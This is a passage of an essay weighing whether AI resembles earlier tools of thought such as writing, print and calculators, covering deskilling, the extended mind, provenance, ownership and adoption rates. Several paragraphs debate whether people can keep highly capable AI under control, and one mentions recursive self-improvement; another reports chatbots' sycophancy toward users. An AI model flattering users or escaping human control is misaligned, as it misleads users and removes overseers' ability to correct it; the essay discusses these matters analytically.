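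If models transmit what people have produced, they should depend on people continuing to produce it, and they may weaken the places where people do so. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the prediction, though programmers may still be sharing what they know on private sites that the study could not cover. A model that condenses text should also lose some of the text's variety, and the experiments on story-writing mostly support this.

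In a post reproduced in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote that seeing LLMs as cultural technologies pushes aside the idea of a singularity, a point at which AI improves itself beyond human control or understanding. Farrell added that by August 2025 even Sam Altman had started to play down talk of human-level AI.

Since then AI systems have proved new theorems, which "retrieval" does not describe well. Farrell and colleagues contrasted human beings, who perceive the world, act in it and set new goals, with cultural technologies, which pass on and organise what human beings create. A 2023 study supported the contrast. Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering them a ruler, a teapot and a stove. Most children saw that they could trace the round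 base of the teapot. The models did worse, perhaps because rulers and compasses so often appear together in text. But Pagel reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That proof took far more invention than the teapot problem.

Defenders of the view can reply that some social technologies also discover things and act. The economist Friedrich Hayek described market competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know, such as the cheapest way to make a product. A company can own property and sue people. So an AI model could prove a theorem or book a flight and still belong in the same class as markets and bureaucracies.

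This reply saves the classification but makes it less useful for prediction, because the class now includes everything from the alphabet to the corporation, and its members have very different effects. Someone who compares AI with writing will ask who can read it and what they are allowed to do with it, while someone who compares it with a bureaucracy will ask who can appeal against its decisions. Both kinds of question arose in the dispute over the Tiv genealogies. The written list had no effect on the Tiv until a British official used it to settle a case, whereas an AI agent could both hold the list and decide the case. Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of large models as a separate question from what kind of technology they are.

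One of the four, the sociologist James Evans, has since moved some way towards the objection. In a later paper, Guilbeault, Evans and colleagues still prefer "cultural and social technology" to "humanlike mind". But they add that the same model is both an instrument for reading a culture and "a new actor rewriting it", and admit that these two ideas are in tension. They propose that the better AI becomes at describing a culture, the worse it becomes at predicting where the culture will go, because AI systems now take part in it. They call this an uncertainty principle, after the one in quantum physics. As a small example, a forecaster who in early 2024 expected the word "delve" to keep becoming more common in podcasts would have been wrong within months.

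### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think that a person and a tool can together make up a single mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the classic case for this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). If they are right, a student who hands work to a chatbot may not have given up any thinking.

In an example from Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes anything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. On this view,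 the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

Clark and Chalmers did not think that every handy object is part of its owner's mind. They pointed to four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

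Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the idea that a tool can be part of a person's thinking, arguing that something can be closely connected to a process of thinking without being part of it. Those who agree with these critics can still use the four features to judge how closely a person and a tool are connected.

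A chatbot on a phone does well on the first two. Many people consult one throughout the day, and typing a question is no harder than leafing through a notebook. But the company that runs it can change or withdraw it overnight, while someone would have to steal Otto's notebook to do the same.

Chatbots have trouble meeting the third condition, that people accept what the tool tells them automatically. Clark wrote in 2010 that access to Google on a phone would fail this test, because people don't accept search results automatically. Chatbots still make mistakes, so a sensible user checks important answers. A careless user who accepts every answer meets the condition better, so if the condition is right, AI extends that user's mind more fully than a sensible user's.

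The fourth depends on how someone uses the chatbot. A person with failing memory might dictate appointments and family news to an AI and ask for them later, which is very close to Otto's case. But a student who asks for an essay on Kant gets ideas they have never considered, let alone accepted. This is more like asking a knowledgeable friend. Clark and Chalmers allowed that another person could in principle be part of one's mind, for instance in a couple who depend on each other's memories, but they thought this would be unusual.

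In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark is optimistic. He argues that humans have always built tools into their thinking, so comparing people's unaided abilities before and after a new tool misses what person and tool can do together. One of his examples is that professional Go players have made more novel moves since AlphaGo. He also says that people will have to learn when to trust these systems and when to question them. This seems to contradict the third condition, though Clark could reply that memory works the same way, since people accept most memories without thought but check those that feel vague. To use a chatbot this way, people would need a similar feeling for when it is likely to be wrong, and fluent text gives them few clues.

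Even if a chatbot can be part of someone's mind, we cannot infer from this whether the person and chatbot together will think well, or what the person will be able to do without it. Otto had already lost his memory to illness, so the notebook could hardly make it worse. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base were still learning, and using it affected what they could do later. The theory does affect how serious it is to take a tool away. Stealing Otto's notebook would be more like injuring him than like ordinary theft, and a company that shuts down a model people depend on might be doing something similar to its users.

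### Appiah on the skills people can afford to lose

Appiah reaches a similar practical conclusion without deciding where the mind ends. He accepts that AI causes deskilling, but thinks the right test is to compare people who use AI with people who don't, rather than comparing people to machines, because most people now work with machines and with one another.

Appiah's main example is the colonoscopy study, in which the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. He compares this with a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients and found that AI assistance raised detection rates by about 20 per cent. He argues that if the system saves lives, doctors would be irresponsible to refuse it out of pride.

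A rise of 20 per cent on the original rate of 28.4 per cent would give about 34.1 per cent with AI. If the system is off for a share f of examinations, the average rate is 34.1(1 − f) + 22.4f. This stays above 28.4 until f reaches about 0.49, so patients as a whole would benefit unless the system were off nearly half the time. The calculation combines figures from different studies and assumes that doctors who have come to rely on AI still gain as much from it as those in the pooled data. If their own skill matters when the AI is on, the true limit is lower.

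Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run. Telegraph operators' skill at Morse code disappeared with the telegraph lines, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand. Scientists who struggle with English can use chatbots to draft official forms. At a Boston bakery that the sociologist Richard Sennett studied, computer controls replaced the bakers' judgement of smell and colour. The owners could then hire a wider range of people, but they paid these workers less, and the workers knew they were not really bakers.

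Appiah says that literacy dulled feats of memory and that calculators damaged mental arithmetic, but researchers have found little sign of either. This hardly weakens his case for AI, since it suggests that earlier tools did less harm than he says.

Appiah also wants people to keep "reserve" skills, which they rarely need but must have in an emergency. A pilot who has spent thousands of hours watching the autopilot, for example, may freeze when it fails. Not everyone needs these skills. The US Naval Academy brought back basic lessons in navigating by the stars because it feared an enemy might jam GPS, though a few competent sailors may be enough to guide a fleet.

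That solution works only if the skilled person is within reach when the tool fails. A fleet can follow the one ship whose navigator can use a sextant. An Inuit traveller whose GPS fails in a storm is alone, and so is a surgeon in the middle of an operation. A shared reserve of skilled people may also be too small if one company supplies the same AI to every hospital and it fails everywhere at once.

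Oversight is a harder problem because it is needed all the time, not only in emergencies. Appiah describes a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time checking it, and he expects expertise to shift from producing work to judging it. But checking well seems to depend on being able to do the work. In one experiment he describes, people were better than AI at telling apart similar species of wrens and woodpeckers, and seeing its suggestions made them better still. AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people who saw its suggestions overruled it too often and did worse than the AI alone.

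Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe the new expert as an "orchestrator", who may have to judge work that they could not do themselves. They warn that companies' use of AI seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to acquire that judgement. Appiah agrees that collaboration requires competence, and suggests regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine, like a pilot's sessions in a flight simulator. Drills can maintain an experienced doctor's skills, but they cannot replace the years of ordinary cases from which the doctor learned. Better AI would not solve this problem either. Susan Gilbert (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, points out that some of the most important consequences of medical AI may come when it works as intended, and a system that is almost always right gives people little practice at catching its mistakes.

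A third kind of reply would apply even to a tool that never failed and needed no supervision. In a paper of November 2026, the philosopher Sasha Mudd criticises what she calls the output standard, judging mental activity only by its products. SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) quotes her definition of the attitude behind it, which "treats machine-style, output-relative performance as a sufficient standard". By that standard, a student's essay is worth the same as an equally good one from a chatbot. Mudd objects that the student's own thinking was part of the reason for writing the essay. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) traces a related idea through Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and Motsamai Molefe, who all held that people have a duty to develop their own faculties.

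Mill's version also applies to decisions, because he thought people develop judgement only by making choices. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* points out that this gives people a reason to choose for themselves even if an AI knows their interests better than they do.

Appiah accepts much of this. He calls the loss of judgement, imagination or empathy "constitutive" deskilling, and considers it the most troubling kind because these capacities make us human. It is hard to tell which tasks exercise them. Appiah mentions a neuroscientist who happily leaves the boilerplate in grant proposals to an LLM, since the writing is only a means of getting the money. A philosophy student writes an essay to learn how to construct an argument, so the same help would defeat the purpose. Trinity's philosophy department gives this reason for its ban, though this reason alone does not rule out uses such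 as asking an AI for objections to an argument the student has already written.

Researchers mostly don't know whether AI is already causing constitutive deskilling. Appiah expects its signs to include shallower conversation, less patience with ambiguity, and stock phrases where people once searched for the right word. Researchers have good data only on wording, where the change in speech has so far been small.

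## Where AI differs from earlier tools

Anyone who predicts AI's effects from those of writing, printing or calculators assumes that AI is enough like them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks people usually make such comparisons to play down AI's importance or its dangers (*Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, The Nerve, 2026, an edited extract from a London event in October 2026). He and others point to several differences that could make the older cases a poor guide.

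### Tools and agents

Harari's main argument is that earlier technologies are tools, whereas AI is an agent. In Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), an interview for El País, he says that a knife cannot decide whether someone uses it to commit murder or cut salad. An armed drone that runs on AI could choose which building to hit. AI also comes up with new ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He also cites AlphaGo, which he says beat a Go champion by inventing a new way to play.

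There is good evidence that AI invents. Go teachers had discouraged some of AlphaGo's moves, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But how much AI decides depends on what people connect it to. If a model only returns text, its user has to act on the text, while the same model can move money if somebody gives it access to a bank account. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, AI's inventiveness is structural, since it follows from how the models work, and its authority is contingent.

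In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan of the Oxford Internet Institute calls Harari's description "erroneous but increasingly dominant". The fullest alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect its effects to be large.

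Narayanan and Kapoor think people will always be tempted to let AI systems carry out larger tasks alone, but they expect safety risks to stop people from giving up too much control. They also argue that people can control AI systems without approving every action, and that requiring approval each time slows the work so much that reviewers start to approve everything without looking. Engineers already limit other machines in more practical ways. A fail-safe returns a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a preset limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

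Harari doubts that any of this would hold against an AI much cleverer than its makers. He says no being has ever controlled a more intelligent one; chickens, for example, do not control humans. Managers supervise employees cleverer than themselves, but Harari expects the gap between AI and people to be at least as wide as the one between people and chickens. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we should compare power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They say people got their power from tools and accumulated knowledge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing and propose limiting the power people give it.

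The disagreement is therefore about whether people can keep a very capable system from gaining power, and earlier tools provide no evidence on that. Limits on AI also work only if its owners want them. Commanders have obvious reasons to let a drone act faster than a person can approve, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so Harari's drone is a harder case for them than an AI that books flights.

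### Pointing to a source and composing an answer

Most people meet AI as a source of information, and here the difference from earlier tools is easier to specify. Qadri and colleagues propose comparing technologies on three points:

- The *site* is the human activity in which people use the technology, such as looking something up.
- The *governing logic* is the principle by which it organises that activity.
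- The *mechanism* is the physical or computational process that puts the principle into effect.

A student who wants to know why the Ottoman Empire adopted printing late can use the index of a history book to find an explanation by a named historian, perhaps alongside a rival one. An LLM breaks the question into tokens, which are short fragments of text, and repeatedly predicts a likely next token from patterns in its training data. The answer may be correct, but the model has not retrieved it from any particular document.

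A book's index and a chatbot have the same site but differ in logic and mechanism. The index points to a source through a list of page numbers, while the chatbot infers an answer by predicting tokens. A library's card catalogue and PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, use other mechanisms but keep the index's logic, because each directs people to a source. By this analysis, a search engine is closer to a card catalogue than to a chatbot, though on a screen it looks more like a chatbot.

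Qadri and colleagues infer from this change that people no longer see where a claim came from and are less likely to stumble on something useful next to what they wanted. Claims from a scientific paper and a chat forum can reach them in the same style. Qadri and colleagues call the loss of provenance structural, because the model cannot produce an answer without first blending its sources.

Provenance is lost when a model works from its training alone, but many chatbots now search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them and can link to them. Qadri and colleagues reply that this reduces the loss without removing it, since the user still reads the model's reworking rather than the source. But a reader of an encyclopedia article with footnotes also reads a reworking, and few people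 would say that the article has no provenance.

Qadri and colleagues also recommend systems that write only from retrieved passages, and models that only query and summarise fixed databases. If such systems work, companies could sell them now, so the loss of provenance in today's chatbots results partly from companies' choices. Qadri and colleagues could answer that these systems use a different mechanism, and that regulators should therefore regulate the mechanism. That is reasonable, but it means that products need not lose provenance even though the loss is inherent in the model on its own.

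A better candidate for a structural difference is that a chatbot gives its users an answer, so checking the source becomes optional even when the links are perfect. Users of an index have to open the book to find the answer. How much this matters depends on the claim. A proof that passes a computer check is valid whoever wrote it, but a claim about a sultan's decree is only as reliable as the evidence that somebody saw the decree.

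Before writing, people usually could not trace where their knowledge came from. The Tiv of Nigeria could not have said who had changed their genealogies, because they had not noticed any change. A chatbot that gives no links is more like an oral tradition than a library in this one respect.

### Moving up to a harder task

Earlier tools usually left people something harder to do. A calculator did the sum, but its user still had to choose the sum and interpret the answer. An LLM can do all three. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this point to work in general. It notes that when machines replaced muscles, people turned to work that used their brains, and asks what brains will be for once machines replace them too.

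The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues in *Thinking will become a hobby* that AI will take over most cognitive work because it is getting better and cheaper and never needs to rest. He predicts that thinking will then become a leisure pursuit, as horse riding did after the motor car and calligraphy did after printing. He wrote this in October 2026, after an OpenAI model had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and says it felt like digging one's own grave.

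Anybody can still learn to ride a horse, and some people do it very well, but few have a reason to. If thinking went the same way, social practice would change first, as thinking lost its place in paid work, and people's mental skills would decline later as fewer of them trained. Riding is now mostly for people with money and time, and mental skill might likewise become a mark of wealth.

Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual, but people in factories now monitor assembly lines, program robots and check quality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar shift with AI, in which more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. They also point out that jobs involve more than their most visible task. Software that can drive on a motorway does not do the rest of a truck driver's job, which includes inspecting the vehicle twice a day, keeping refrigerated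 food at the right temperature, making repairs, dealing with customers and doing paperwork.

Some argue that once a machine can do a kind of work cheaply, that work stops being worth much, and people turn to whatever machines cannot yet do. This describes past automation well, but it does not show that there will always be something left for people to turn to.

So far the job figures fit their prediction better than Spinellis's. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that in May 2026 US unemployment was still under 5 per cent and economic growth was average. These figures don't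 show that people have moved to harder tasks. The Mayo Clinic may just be doing more scans, and national averages can hide a fall in the entry-level jobs where people learn.

Employment also responds slowly, so it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They thought chess was unusual because it rewards fast calculation, and that people were already near the limit of possible performance at tasks such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason to think people were near the limit at forecasting, because evolution on the African savannah had not selected for it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,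 that they were comparing AI with trained people who use tools, including AI.

That comparison makes the prediction very hard to refute, because a person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI by copying its answer. For the same reason, the pair's performance does not show that the person contributes anything. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the human half of a chess team can do little better than defer to the machine. AI has since solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades, so at least part of research mathematics now resembles chess in this respect. Someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, but that takes few people compared with the number who used to prove theorems.

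Kallel and El Louadi point to a lack of evidence on whether people use the time AI saves them to take on harder problems. If a programmer who no longer answers routine questions uses the time to solve harder problems in public, shared knowledge could grow. Systematic evidence of this would, in their view, refute the central mechanism of the knowledge-collapse model. Studies of AI at work have mostly measured how quickly and well people finish their existing tasks, not what they do with the effort saved. A study that followed the same workers for a year and recorded how they used the saved hours would help settle the question.

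### Conversation and what people want

A printed book has the same words for every reader, while a chatbot replies to one person at a time. *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press*, a blog essay by a teacher of critical thinking, argues that this difference also affects the readers themselves. A difficult book makes its readers practise patience, and they can tell the author's ideas from their own. Someone who develops an idea with a chatbot gets replies partly shaped by their own questions and assumptions, so they may lose track of whose idea it is. A reader's comment on the essay adds that books do not collect their readers' secrets to sell them something.

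A chatbot remedies the fault that Socrates found in writing, since it can answer questions and explain a point in other words. This ability also makes hints from an AI tutor useful. But software that adapts to each person can also adapt to what that person likes to hear. Researchers call models' tendency to flatter and agree with their users sycophancy. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harmful effects of sycophancy and the popularity of AI companions took most observers by surprise.

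Their prediction about persuasion would, if correct, limit how far an AI could manipulate people. They also criticise the tests that seem to show AI is persuasive. In some tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others, they gave a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any AI. These are good criticisms, but the prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, which is different from changing what they want. A teenager who comes to prefer a chatbot's company to that of friends may be doing what they want and still be worse off by the standards they had a year earlier.

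AI is less unusual here if one compares it with social media instead of books. Arianna Huffington, founder of Thrive Global, repeats Harari's example of Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar. In her account, they learned that outrage kept people engaged and promoted it, although nobody had told them to. Those algorithms did not hold conversations, but preachers and salespeople do, and they were changing people's wants long before computers. AI combines conversation with the reach of social media, so a company can talk individually with hundreds of millions of people at once.

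There is little direct evidence on whether AI changes what people want. In the picture-guessing experiment, people adopted a chatbot's word for an object and almost none of them noticed, so conversation with AI can influence people without their knowledge. But adopting a word is a much smaller change than wanting a different life. Tests of unaided performance measure skills, so they would miss a change in wants. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to use a companion chatbot for some months, take it away, and record how they then choose to spend their time and with whom.

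### Who owns the models

By 1500 Europe's presses had many different owners, so when the authorities closed one print shop, readers could often get the same pamphlet from another town. Eisenstein argued that print helped dissenters because nobody could recall every copy of a pamphlet. Training the strongest AI models costs so much that only a few companies do it. Those companies can change or withdraw a model for all its users overnight, and users then have no old copy to compare with the new one.

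Users also have more trouble finding out who is responsible for an answer. Qadri and colleagues compare an LLM with an encyclopedia, since both condense a large body of claims into something short. Specialists sign an encyclopedia's entries, and historians can still study and criticise Denis Diderot's decisions about what to include in the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. A model's answers come from numerical weights shaped by all of its training, so no contributor is responsible for a particular claim. The model may answer the same question differently another time, but it does not show users where its sources disagreed. Concealing a claim's origin once took deliberate effort, such as censorship, whereas with LLMs the origin is hidden unless someone works to recover it.

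Some of this opacity is the companies' choice. Qadri and colleagues concede that models may be opaque partly because companies do not publish their training data, build few auditing systems and invest too little in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A regulator could require companies to publish their training data now. This would not produce a signed entry for each answer, but outsiders could check what a model had learned from.

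Concentrated ownership is common in the history of technology, though the early press was different. Thompson, summarising the case for treating AI as a normal technology, lists railways, Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T, all of which became so powerful that governments had to intervene. Control of two recent tools of thought is also concentrated, since the US government runs GPS and one company dominates web search. Early printers did not always operate freely either, as censorship in Cologne and the Ottoman sultan's control of Arabic-script printing show.

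Narayanan and Kapoor also take this difference seriously. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere when it malfunctions. They argue that the concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and they recommend decentralisation. Some companies already publish the weights of their models, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy that the company cannot later revise. These models are somewhat weaker than the best ones, but users who want stable behaviour more than peak performance, such as a school that wants the same tutor all year, can already have it.

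### How fast AI is spreading

The first printed arithmetic book appeared about 25 years after Gutenberg's press, and schools were still arguing about calculators 25 years after the devices became cheap. Many people think institutions will have much less time to adapt to AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that Americans took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that people have adopted AI faster than most earlier technologies, but also that new technologies in general now spread more quickly.

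Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons measure the wrong thing. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, people choosing to use those products, and firms, laws and habits adjusting. They expect that adjustment to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electric motors brought little gain in productivity. Factory owners saved little by putting a motor into an old building. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

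A survey from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time on the tasks it is used for, that would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

Later surveys give a more detailed picture. The table combines several, which did not all ask the same question.

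| When | Who | What the survey measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Americans aged 18–64 | Any use of generative AI | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | US workers | Use for work in the previous week | 27% | Bick and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | US workers | Use for work | 43% | Nielsen, in *AI Use in the Real World* |
| Early 2026 | Workers in six European countries | Use for work | 32% | Nielsen |
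| November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms | Use in at least one business function | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| May 2026 | People in the US | Any use of generative AI | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) |

These figures support both sides. The share of Americans who use AI has grown quickly, but only a quarter of users, or about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that they use it every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI by January used it in three functions or fewer. Firms expected the overall share using AI to reach 22 per cent within six months. In December, Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" reported that about a quarter of firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures,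 so adoption has grown at roughly the steady pace that firms forecast.

Some of the evidence that people are adopting AI slowly is out of date. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's early growth was misleading, because it reached 100 million users in two months but had only about 200 million a year later. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that fewer than 1 per cent of users chose ChatGPT's "thinking" models on any given day, but GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, had already raised that share sharply.

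The gap in AI use between America and Europe suggests that institutions can slow its adoption. In America 43 per cent of workers use AI, compared with 32 per cent in Europe. Workers in both places can use the same chatbots, so the technology cannot explain the gap. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) attributes much of it to the kinds of workers and firms in each country. It also finds that AI use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

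But a tool can change its users' skills before any institution has reorganised itself. Electricity raised output only after owners had rebuilt their factories, while a pupil can stop doing their own homework on the day they open a chatbot. AI's effects on productivity may well take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but in the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, pupils' exam scores fell within six months of their starting to use AI. Slow institutions make this worse, because pupils keep losing practice until schools change their assignments.

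In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why AI feels faster than the internet did. In the 1990s people heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and used it sparingly at first because the connection was slow and expensive. These delays gave them time to learn. Companies now release a new AI ability to everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it.

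Critics also object that slow effects would not make AI normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, argues that gradual arrival would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because something without precedent could also arrive gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in part when they write that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that their main claim concerns cause and effect. On their account, the benefits and harms come from how people use AI, which gives people many chances to influence them.

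The most serious challenge to that account is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this by 2028 at 60 per cent. No earlier tool of thought improved itself, so their history is no guide to the pace of change if AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the software, such as regulation and the time real-world experiments take, would still hold AI back. But they admit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way. Farrell and Shalizi are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Clark. Their *AI as Social Technology* (2026) criticises forecasters who write as if AI would dissolve human institutions.

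### The view that no tool changes human nature

Harari thinks AI is unprecedented. According to Huffington, he also seems to regard human nature as roughly fixed and expects algorithms to exploit its weaknesses. These beliefs are compatible, because if people evolved to crave approval, a flattering chatbot can use that craving without changing it. Huffington disagrees with Harari mainly because she has more faith in people's ability to change as individuals.

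Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite attitude to AI but take a similar view of biology. They write that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, and that knowledge and tools account for the enormous difference in what each can do. Machery defines human nature as the traits that people share because they evolved them, and AI cannot have changed those in four years.

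The essay by oliviahelens, in a version posted on LessWrong, argues that AI might be "more transformative for what it means to be human" than any earlier technology. No study of genes could test this claim, and a study of skills could test only part of it, because people often take "what it means to be human" to include what they value and how they see themselves. Harari gives religion as an example. He expects AI to take over everything that people make from words, including the interpretation of sacred texts, and says every believer will then face the question "am I made of words, or of something beyond words?"

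Catholic teaching has long held that God made human beings in his own image, and that this gives everyone the same dignity, whatever they can or cannot do. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On the Catholic view, someone who loses every skill to a machine keeps all their worth, and no tool can change human nature in this deepest sense. A believer can still object strongly to particular uses of AI, because people can be treated as if their worth depended on their output.

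Hull would agree that AI cannot change the human essence, but only because he thought there was none, and so nothing to base an ethics on. Catholics believe that human nature is why some uses of a tool are wrong.
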